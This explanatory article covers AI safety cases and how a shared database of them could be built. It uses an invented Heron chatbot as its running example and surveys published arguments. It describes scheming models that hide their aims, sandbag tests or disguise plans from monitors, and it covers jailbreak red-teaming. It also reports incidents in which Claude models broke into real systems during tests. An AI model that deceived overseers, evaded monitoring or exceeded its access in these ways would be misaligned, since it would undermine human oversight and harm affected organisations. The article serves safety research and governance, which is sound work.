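# Shared databases of AI safety cases: what they would contain, how they could be built, and whether developers can agree on standards

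## What a safety case is and what a database of them would be

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write them because regulators will not license their installations without one, and the practice has spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have also wanted safety cases for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which many products are built. The most capable of these are called frontier models. If many developers wrote safety cases, a shared database could collect them, and readers could look up the argument for one company's model, see which tests it rests on and compare it with the argument for a competitor's.

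Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following prescribed design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the change to safety cases followed accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led critics to object that the rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its own plant as a whole. A safety case requires the company to argue that its system is safe, and reviewers presume it unsafe until the argument convinces them. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether the method prevents accidents; practitioners mostly think it works, and critics say it can breed false confidence.

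### The four parts

Definitions of a safety case differ slightly in wording. The British defence standard quoted on the website of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) refers to "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe. All the definitions tie safety to a particular context, so nobody can write a safety case for a model in general. Buhl and colleagues divide the definition into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

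Scope is the range of conditions under which the argument holds: which version of the model, with which safeguards, available to whom, and for how long. In Buhl and colleagues' example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer needs a new case. Scope is hard to define for general-purpose models because people use them in open-ended ways and no one can check every scenario separately. Developers may have to write narrower cases for particular applications.

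The objectives define what "safe enough" means. An objective can be a numerical limit; in the same sketch, for example, the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people must be below one in ten million. It can also be a comparison (a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver) or a stand-in for risk, such as a level of capability that the model must stay below. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to use the looser kinds and later ones to move towards direct measures of risk. All of these objectives concern outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available techniques" is not an objective, because it describes a process and could be true of a dangerous model.

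In the arguments, the developer breaks an objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence for each is sufficient. A developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm (an inability argument), or accept that it has the capability and argue that protective measures keep the risk low (a safeguards argument). Buhl and colleagues expected the first AI safety cases to rely on inability arguments, and expected those arguments to stop working as models improved. Evidence is any observable fact that supports a claim, such as test results, expert judgements, mathematical models or records of procedures.

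### A small example

Heron is an imaginary chatbot that its developer plans to open to anyone with a free account. The dangerous task in its safety case is breaking into a company's computer network. The top claim is that this release of Heron does not make that task materially easier for a person without hacking skills.

The developer splits this into two sub-claims, one for each way in which Heron might help. One sub-claim is that Heron cannot complete a break-in by itself, even with ordinary hacking tools. The evidence is a test in which Heron made fifty attempts on practice networks and failed every time. The other sub-claim is that a novice with Heron does no better than a novice with a search engine. Here the evidence is a trial with sixty volunteers, thirty in each group, in which two people from each group got in. (All these figures are invented.)

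Even in a case this small, the evidence is much weaker than the claim requires. If the attempts are independent, zero successes in fifty is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of almost 6%, since 0.942 multiplied by itself fifty times is about 0.05. A trial with thirty people in each group would detect only a large difference. No practical number of such tests could show that an objective like one in ten million had been met. The remaining support has to come from argument about how many people would try, what else would stop them and how much damage a success would do.

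Reviewers test that reasoning by raising defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence in a safety case might fail. Suppose a reviewer of the Heron case writes, "The testers cut off each attempt after one hour, and a real attacker would not." Until somebody investigates, the sub-claim about Heron's own ability counts as unsupported, and so does the top claim above it. The developer repeats the fifty attempts with a limit of forty hours. If Heron still fails every time, the developer has refuted the defeater and can keep it on file with the answer, so the next reviewer doesn't have to repeat the work. If Heron gets into four networks, the defeater stands. The developer could then add safeguards and argue from those, narrow the release or, if the remaining risk is small enough, openly record it as a risk it accepts.

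In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documentation that should precede frontier training runs. The guidelines include a search for defeaters. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a team member who did not write the documentation must look for flaws in it and draft a dissenting report, and the training team must respond.

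### Drawing the argument

Safety engineers often draw such an argument as a tree, with the top claim above and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations are common. Claims Arguments Evidence, or CAE, comes from the safety consultancy Adelard. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s; SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, published the third version of its standard in 2021. The Heron case would look like this in each:

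| Part of the Heron case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim and the two sub-claims | Claims, in ovals | Goals, in rectangles |
| The split into "Heron alone" and "Heron helping a novice" | An argument, in a rounded box | A strategy, in a parallelogram |
| The fifty attempts; the trial with volunteers | Evidence, with a link to the test report | Solutions, in circles |
| "Public release, free accounts" | Text inside the claim | A context box, joined by a hollow-headed arrow |
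| "One hour is too short" | A red oval beside its target, in a recent extension | A goal with a dashed arrow to its target, and a cross over the target if the challenge succeeds |

CAE and GSN differ mostly in convention. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, an author may leave out the argument box where the intended readers will find the reasoning obvious. GSN has a separate symbol for assumptions and forbids loops, in which a claim would end up supporting itself. The UK defence ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques for the same job.

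In CAE, an "argument" is the single link between a claim and its support, whereas Buhl and colleagues use the word for the whole hierarchy of claims. Developers would therefore fill in a database field called "argument" differently unless the term was defined first. A neat diagram also does not show that a case is sound. SCSC states in its standard that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

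### Documents that resemble a safety case

Heron's developer would write several other documents that share material with the safety case, and a database that mixed these documents with safety cases would mislead its readers.

The company's safety framework predates Heron and applies to all the company's models. It requires staff to test each model for hacking ability and to add safeguards, or stop, if the model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a real example, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, along with matters such as incident response. Showing that Heron stays below the company's threshold is a start on a safety case, but as Buhl and colleagues point out, the developer must also justify the framework itself by explaining why a model below the threshold poses an acceptable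 risk.

On the day of release, the developer publishes a system card, which describes Heron and gives its test scores. The card reports the fifty failed attempts, and readers will probably infer that Heron is safe in this respect. Buhl and colleagues write that system cards arguably already contain inability arguments. But the developer has not written out the steps from the score to the conclusion, so a critic has to guess the reasoning before criticizing it.

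A risk report on Heron would cover much of the same material as the safety case, including the threats, the tests and the developer's estimate of the remaining risk. But the developer can conclude in a risk report that the danger is moderate, or that nobody knows how large it is, while a safety case that ends either way has failed.

A company writes an incident report after something has gone wrong. If a customer had used Heron to break into a supplier's network in May, for example, the report would explain how it happened and what the company changed. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines provide for publishing the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents once the investigations close. An incident report does not argue that a system is safe, but it can serve as a defeater, with evidence attached, if someone adds it to the Heron safety case.

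Much of what researchers have published as AI safety cases is incomplete. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, distinguishes sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system, from templates, which are reusable skeletons with blanks to fill in. They also wrote that nobody could yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, because nobody knew how to make the arguments robust. Developers' ambitions have grown since then, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". For some time, then, a database would hold many partial attempts, and readers would need to know how complete each one was.

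Each record in the database would be one version of one safety case for one system in one context. The same model, Heron, would have separate records for its public release and for its use inside the company with access to the company's servers.

### Three meanings of "unified"

A "unified" database of safety cases could mean a shared format for the cases, a shared place to store them or a shared standard for accepting them. Any one of these can exist without the other two.

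When developers share a format, their safety cases have the same parts under the same names. Developers can share a format without a database. SCSC publishes its GSN material under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, so Heron's developer and all its competitors could draw their cases in GSN without showing them to anyone.

A shared store is one place that holds everybody's documents, regardless of who has permission to read them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a small example. It lists the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Each company used its own outline, so the page is a store without a common format. The documents it lists are also policies that apply to a whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system.

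A shared standard of acceptance is an agreed answer to the question of how safe is safe enough, and it belongs to the objectives of a safety case. A regulator that reviews the cases typically sets the objectives, but developers can also choose their own. Suppose a competitor's chatbot, Plover, succeeds in one of fifty attempts, and its developer also calls it safe. Both developers use GSN and file their cases in the same database. A reader can see exactly where the two cases differ but has no agreed basis for accepting or rejecting either.

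A standards body could also set a standard for the whole industry without holding any safety cases. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were planning in 2026 to found a body of their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Of a format, a database and a standard, developers will probably find the format easiest to accept and the standard hardest, because a company that adopts a real standard may find that its next model does not meet it.

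### What exists in December 2026

As of December 2026, no complete, shared database of AI safety cases is publicly known, though a regulator or a group of companies could conceivably keep a confidential one.

Existing resources are only partial. In August 2024 AISI set out to become a hub for research on safety case sketches and to publish them, where possible, for anyone to inspect and build on. Its list of posts on the subject runs from that month to February 2025. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates and classifies arguments into five types and evidence into seven families. SCSC maintains a web repository of GSN resources, which is meant to include catalogues of argument patterns from any field of engineering. These resources are materials for writing safety cases, and a reader could not learn from them why a given developer considers a given model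 safe.

There are three positions on what should fill the gap. The first is that all developers should file their safety cases in a single public database, in a format that lets outsiders compare them. The second is that developers should submit them to regulators in confidence, because a useful safety case contains details that would help attackers and competitors. The third is that there should be no common template, because developers will fill it in instead of thinking about how their own system could fail.

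## The safety arguments that developers and researchers have published

A database of AI safety cases launched in December 2026 could start with about nine documents. Most of them concern hypothetical systems and were written mainly to find out what a good argument would need. Developers, who have the real models and the test results, have published less. The two oldest documents date from November 2024. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, outlines how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The other concerns models that might deceive their developers. Concern about deception has dominated the field since AISI announced in August 2024 that its safety case sketches would focus on loss of control and autonomy.

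### From hours of red-teaming to an estimate of harm

Once a model can help someone do serious damage, its developer needs a safeguards argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines both inability and safeguards cases for misuse. The most detailed public example of a safeguards argument is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. It describes a hypothetical AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. Its top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, which might be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money.

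The assumed attackers are novices with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. To stop these attackers, the developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs automatic filters on requests and answers. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the filters against newly discovered jailbreaks.

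Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. The developer pays a red team to break the safeguards and get the answers. It scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against hours spent. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the red-teamers keep their accounts and the developer adds to their times the delay each ban would have caused. A second red team measures that delay by trying to get past the identity checks.

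The developer still has to convert hours into harm, and Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. Let *f(t)* describe how long people are willing to keep trying, and let *p(t)* be the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The expected harm per year is then

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

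The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. Safeguards change *p* by slowing the novice down. If a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day, then *r* requests take *r/Q* days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the extra time spent evading them, estimated from the red team's curves. The novice's chances are the same at each stage of the project, but each stage comes later, when more people have given up.

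Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that a later version of Heron could help a novice with an attack that takes ninety requests. Twenty people try each year. Without safeguards, they can make three requests a day and finish in thirty days. Half of them persist that long, and one in ten of those succeeds, which makes one success a year. If safeguards add sixty days, and only one person in twenty persists for all ninety, the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year. Without Heron, the same people might achieve 0.01 successes a year, so Heron adds 0.09. The developer multiplies that by the damage from a success and compares the result with its threshold.

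The estimate goes out of date as users discover new jailbreaks. The developer therefore promises to release the assistant only if the estimate is below the threshold, to continue red-teaming after release, and to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the risk is on course to cross the threshold. Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month limit in a simulation where a universal jailbreak, which unlocks every kind of request, appears after release. The risk took three months to cross the threshold with their example settings, but other settings would give a different time. They say they chose the one-month limit arbitrarily. They also assume that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, which seems optimistic if somebody posts it on a popular forum.

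Readers can follow this argument from the tests to the conclusion and see how much of it rests on opinion. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions and parameters err on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues support the claim that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. They wrote that in May 2025, so a developer would have to check it again before copying it into a new case.

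Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method also does not suit attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, because the developer could not react in time. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI presents the case as one route among several and expects developers to adapt it, some to set stricter thresholds and others to address different threats. A database could therefore hold two adapted cases that share a layout but have risk estimates that nobody could meaningfully compare.

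### Models that might hide their aims

A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues aims its developer did not intend. It might deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks those abilities than the same score would be for an honest model.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the risk into three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. The overall risk is their product, so a developer can show that it is tiny by showing that any one of them is tiny. Balesni and colleagues use the formula mainly to organize the reasoning, and they think actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

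Balesni and colleagues offer three main arguments. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of scheming, that it could not do catastrophic harm even if nobody tried to stop it, or that protective measures would hold even if it tried to get around them. They give only a supporting role to arguments that a model able to scheme is unlikely to do so, because the science behind those arguments was too immature.

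To test whether a model can scheme, evaluators give it a goal and a strong incentive to deceive its overseers, then see whether it works out that deception would help it reach the goal. If the model can plan only in readable text, a monitor can catch it planning to deceive. Monitoring is much harder if the model can disguise its plans within the text. Balesni and colleagues thought the methods of 2024 could not show that monitoring was reliable for a model that can plan without writing anything down.

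A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues point out that when a test is meant to show that a model is too limited to scheme, a developer can't use that same limit to argue that the model isn't sandbagging the test. The developer could instead train the model on examples of excellent performance at nearly identical tasks, so that it has trouble feigning incompetence at the real ones. This works only if the examples come from a source at least as capable as the model and the model can't resist the training. Balesni and colleagues conclude that developers had not yet confidently met many of the assumptions that these arguments need.

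Google DeepMind took up the inability argument in 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues present five tests of a model's ability to reason about oversight and circumvent it (stealth) and eleven of its ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment (situational awareness). They argue that a model that does not succeed on these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. None of the frontier models they tested reached a worrying level in either area. These results are more useful for a database than the 2024 sketch because they concern real models, but they apply only to the models tested. A developer has to repeat the tests on each new model and cannot use the argument for one that succeeds.

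After that, a developer may need to argue that a model capable of sabotage would not commit it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by researchers at AISI, sketches such an argument for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answer to a judge. The developer hopes that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognize it once the opponent has pointed it out.

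The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debating; an agent that debates well is mostly honest; it will not become much less honest in use, because the training continues; and its work can tolerate some errors. The step from debating well to honesty looks the hardest to support. An agent might win debates by some other means, or never try the highest-scoring strategies, so the researchers also want guarantees that it explored enough strategies during training. They drew the whole argument in CAE and marked in grey the parts of a complete case that they had not worked out. They call the argument "not strong with current techniques". AISI has used it mostly as a research plan and based the alignment part of its research agenda on it.

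*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake et al., 2025) sketches arguments about a narrower danger, that a model used inside a company manipulates employees. Other researchers have written safety cases for using a model that its developer does not trust, with containment and monitoring as the main protection.

### Anthropic's reports on its own models

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, a model it had already released. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. Anthropic did not think these two points were sufficient by themselves, so it also examined specific routes to disaster, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, and what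 would prevent each one. Anthropic calls the document a risk report, but it contains most of the parts of a safety case.

The newest full successor is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, and builds on eight claims, which in simpler words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
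2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will probably do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will probably do little harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
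6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the unnoticed, pervasive kind.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The safeguards are least reliable against unnoticed, pervasive misalignment, so the safety argument depends heavily on the third claim. Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the details of these models' training, and tests of their alignment. It says that the first and last make such misalignment unlikely, and the middle two only somewhat unlikely. It concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

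That is reasonable if the four lines of evidence can fail independently. If each had a one-in-four chance (an invented figure) of missing a badly misaligned model, and the misses were unrelated, all four would miss it about once in 256 times. But a model that recognized tests and behaved well in them could undermine several lines of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment, and adds that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

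Anthropic has become less confident since the pilot that the risk from misalignment is very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organizations. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

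Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, including the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The disclosures worked as defeaters should, because they led Anthropic to change its published conclusion. The first search also shows how easily a claim like "we looked and found only three" can be overturned.

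Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the alignment risk section of the model's system card as a "delta", a statement of what has changed since the previous assessment. A reader has to combine the August report with later updates to reconstruct the current argument.

### OpenAI's requirements for training runs

Most of these arguments concern a model that is in use or soon will be. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in other industries start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they decommission the system. OpenAI took a step towards that with its guidelines of 28 September 2026. They apply to frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI conceded that matching the rigour of aviation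 or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

The documentation describes three layers of protection. The alignment layer concerns what the model learns. Staff and automated tools review the training data, adjust the graders and repair tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. They also track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. In the containment layer, the company secures the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs) and the systems around it, and has testers attack both continually. It also keeps tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. The monitoring layer should miss few cases of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses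 automatically.

The dissenting report includes an independent assessment of the risk. Once it has been answered, the documents go to senior reviewers, who include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leaders of a training run are directly accountable for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in their performance reviews. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

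An individual veto is stronger than a majority vote because a single worried reviewer can stop the training, but the reviewers named are executives of the company that wants the model. The guidelines also give auditors, and internal bodies such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, enough access to check the documents. For outsiders, the dissent and the reply might be the most informative part of a database record, since they would show where people who knew the system disagreed. In 卜's account, however, OpenAI promises to publish its incident findings but not the safety documentation.

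OpenAI issued the guidelines while it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, explains that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and was prompted by a research model gaining limited internet access. The paper also extends the approach beyond training. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI relies mainly on containment during research, adds alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and adds safeguards against misuse for public release.

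OpenAI also gives more detail than it did in September. It says that frontier training runs have no live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor with access could measure that delay. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of the people who developed these methods: Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the 2024 scheming sketch. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and they urge OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors. No completed OpenAI safety case is publicly known.

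### The inventory

The remaining document, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), contains a library of templates and appears to be another version of *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. The templates are for awkward situations that are common in AI, such as when a developer can discover a model's capabilities only by testing it, or has to argue about added risk without a reliable baseline.

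A database could include the safety arguments in the table below, which leaves out the work on containing untrusted models. If a system is hypothetical, the last column has a dash because there are no test results for an outsider to check.

| Title and authors | Date | System | Risk | Type of argument | Main evidence | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI | Nov 2024 | Hypothetical | Cyber offence | Inability | Tests on stand-in tasks | – |
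| *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni and colleagues | Nov 2024 | Hypothetical | Scheming | Inability and safeguards, with support from alignment | Tests of capability and of safeguards | – |
| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues | May 2025 | Hypothetical | Misuse by novices | Safeguards | Red-teaming, uplift model, expert judgement | – |
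| *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, AISI | May 2025 | Hypothetical | Sabotage of AI research | Alignment | Theory and experiments on debate | – |
| *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues, Google DeepMind | 2025 | Real frontier models | Scheming | Inability | Sixteen tests | None known |
| *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake and colleagues | 2025 | Hypothetical | Manipulation of employees | Inability, safeguards, trustworthiness | Proposed tests | – |
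| Pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic | Oct 2025 | Real: Claude Opus 4 | Sabotage | Inability, safeguards, trustworthiness | Capability and alignment tests, monitoring | METR |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | Jan 2026 | None (templates) | Any | Five types | Seven families | – |
| *Risk Report*, Anthropic | Aug 2026 | Real: Claude Mythos 5, Model 2 and others | Misalignment, among others | Inability, alignment, safeguards | Tests, training history, monitoring | Contains a review by Claude, which is not an outside one |

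Three of the nine entries concern real models, and they come from two developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of the three are risk reports, so a database that defined safety cases strictly might contain only one entry about real models, a set of tests with an accompanying argument.

Six of the nine entries are about what a misaligned model might do. Only two are about misuse, and both use hypothetical systems. Chemical and biological weapons have no separate entry, but Anthropic judged in the September system card that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. No entry is devoted to nuclear or radiological weapons, or to manipulation of the public.

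## What one record would contain

The nine documents in the inventory have no common layout, so a reader would have to read two of them in full to find out which assumptions they share. If developers filled in the same fields, the reader could compare two records field by field. The twelve fields proposed below combine parts of existing templates and standards, and no developer uses this exact set. All the entries for Heron, the imaginary chatbot, are invented.

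| Field | Entry for Heron | Why the database needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Heron 1.3, tested in a version without refusal training or filters | Results for one version may not hold for the next |
| Context of use | Public website, free accounts; nobody outside the company can download the model | The same model may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another |
| Risk and threshold | Cyberattacks on essential services; Heron must not raise a technically minded amateur to the level of a junior professional | Two developers can both write "safe" and mean different limits |
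| Top claim | "This release of Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk" | Reviewers need one sentence to accept or dispute |
| Argument graph | Claims, with links to whatever supports them | Readers can see which conclusions fall if a test turns out to be wrong |
| Evidence items | Two test reports, with the settings of each test | Scores mean little without the settings |
| Assumptions | For example, that the developer has thought of every important way in which a test could understate Heron's abilities | Readers can tell what the developer supported from what it took for granted |
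| Defeaters and answers | Seven defeaters, four of them open | Readers can see the known weaknesses |
| Confidence | Moderate | Developers are surer of some claims than of others |
| Assessor | An outside testing company, which chose the tasks and repeated one test | The developer has an interest in the result |
| Status | Incomplete | Readers might mistake a draft for a finished argument |
| Who may read it | Everyone, apart from the test tasks | Some details would help attackers |

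The assessor field needs to state what the assessor did, as well as its name. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of frontier AI companies, outside assessment can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. A testing company might do only one of these. In Heron's case, the company repeated a test, which does not mean that it agrees with the argument based on the result.

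### Turning a template into a record

The argument graph is the hardest field to fill in. Heron's developer could start from *Safety case template for frontier AI*, the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. The template goes from an overall objective to risk models, then test tasks, then results. Every claim, piece of evidence and defeater in it is numbered, so converting it into a record is fairly mechanical.

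The top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also include similar claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues expressed the threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk limit. Heron's threshold is therefore a level of skill, with no probability attached.

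The developer next divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which nobody has thought of yet. It can test Heron only on the conventional ones, so for novel attacks it has to monitor how people use Heron, promise to revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and keep an emergency procedure for taking Heron offline. Although the template is for an inability argument, this branch depends on the developer reacting in time. The branch would be even weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the developer could not recall the copies.

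For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues define seven levels of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. Their worked example uses the second level, the "technical non-expert". This might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. The next level up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that Heron does not enable the non-expert to perform like an apprentice.

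Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. But AI models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard, so Heron's developer would benefit from including a few difficult tasks to check this reasoning.

Heron can't be tested on a real power station, so the developer needs proxy tasks that are practical to run and whose results should track the ability in question. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of characters from a target system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Heron solves six of forty discovery tasks and two of thirty exploitation tasks, and that apprentices without AI solve 45%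 and 35% on average. Heron's 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 29% for discovery and about 2% to 21% for exploitation, so it is clearly below the apprentices on both sets.

That supports the claim about Heron's scores, but the developer must also show that the challenges resemble real attacks and that the apprentices' averages are sound. It can use experiments and expert opinion for both, although volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers. The developer must also show that the tests drew out everything Heron can do. For a demanding risk model, that means trying many prompts, giving Heron tools and fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of solved tasks).

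Heron worked alone in these tests. A non-expert with Heron might do much better than either would alone, and the developer would need a human uplift study to find out. The earlier trial with sixty volunteers involved a different task, so the developer can't reuse it here. The developer marks the claim about people working with Heron as needing support, which leaves the top claim unsupported too. The record's status is therefore "incomplete", even though Heron failed most of the tasks.

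The template also contains defeaters. The table gives six of them in simpler words, plus one that an imaginary reviewer has added:

| Defeater | The developer's answer (invented) | State |
|---|---|---|
| A novel attack could do harm before monitoring detects it | None yet | Open |
| The developer would lose money by shutting Heron down, so it might hesitate | None yet | Open |
| The risk models may omit attack methods that governments keep secret | A national cybersecurity agency reviewed the list | Answered |
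| Evaluators may choose tasks at which Heron does badly | An outside company chose the tasks | Answered |
| Separate scores may not show what Heron can do when it combines skills | None yet | Open |
| Attackers may know better ways to draw out Heron's abilities | Heron's scores are far below the apprentices' averages | Answered |
| Added by the reviewer: each test attempt stopped at $40, and the attacker has $1,000 | None yet | Open |

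The reviewer found the last defeater by comparing two entries in the record, the attacker's budget and the test's. This defeater also weakens the answer in the row above, because if Heron does much better with more money, its scores may no longer be far below the apprentices' averages.

The developer of one of the strongest models of 2026 probably could not complete this record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that AI models are rapidly surpassing expert baselines. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers later tests by the institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both simulated attacks on company networks, one of them 32 steps long. The developer of such a model could keep the twelve fields but would need a safeguards argument in the graph.

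### Test results that readers can compare

Suppose Plover, the competitor's chatbot, solves 20% of the discovery tasks and Heron solves 15%. This suggests that Plover is slightly better at hacking, but only if the two developers tested in the same way.

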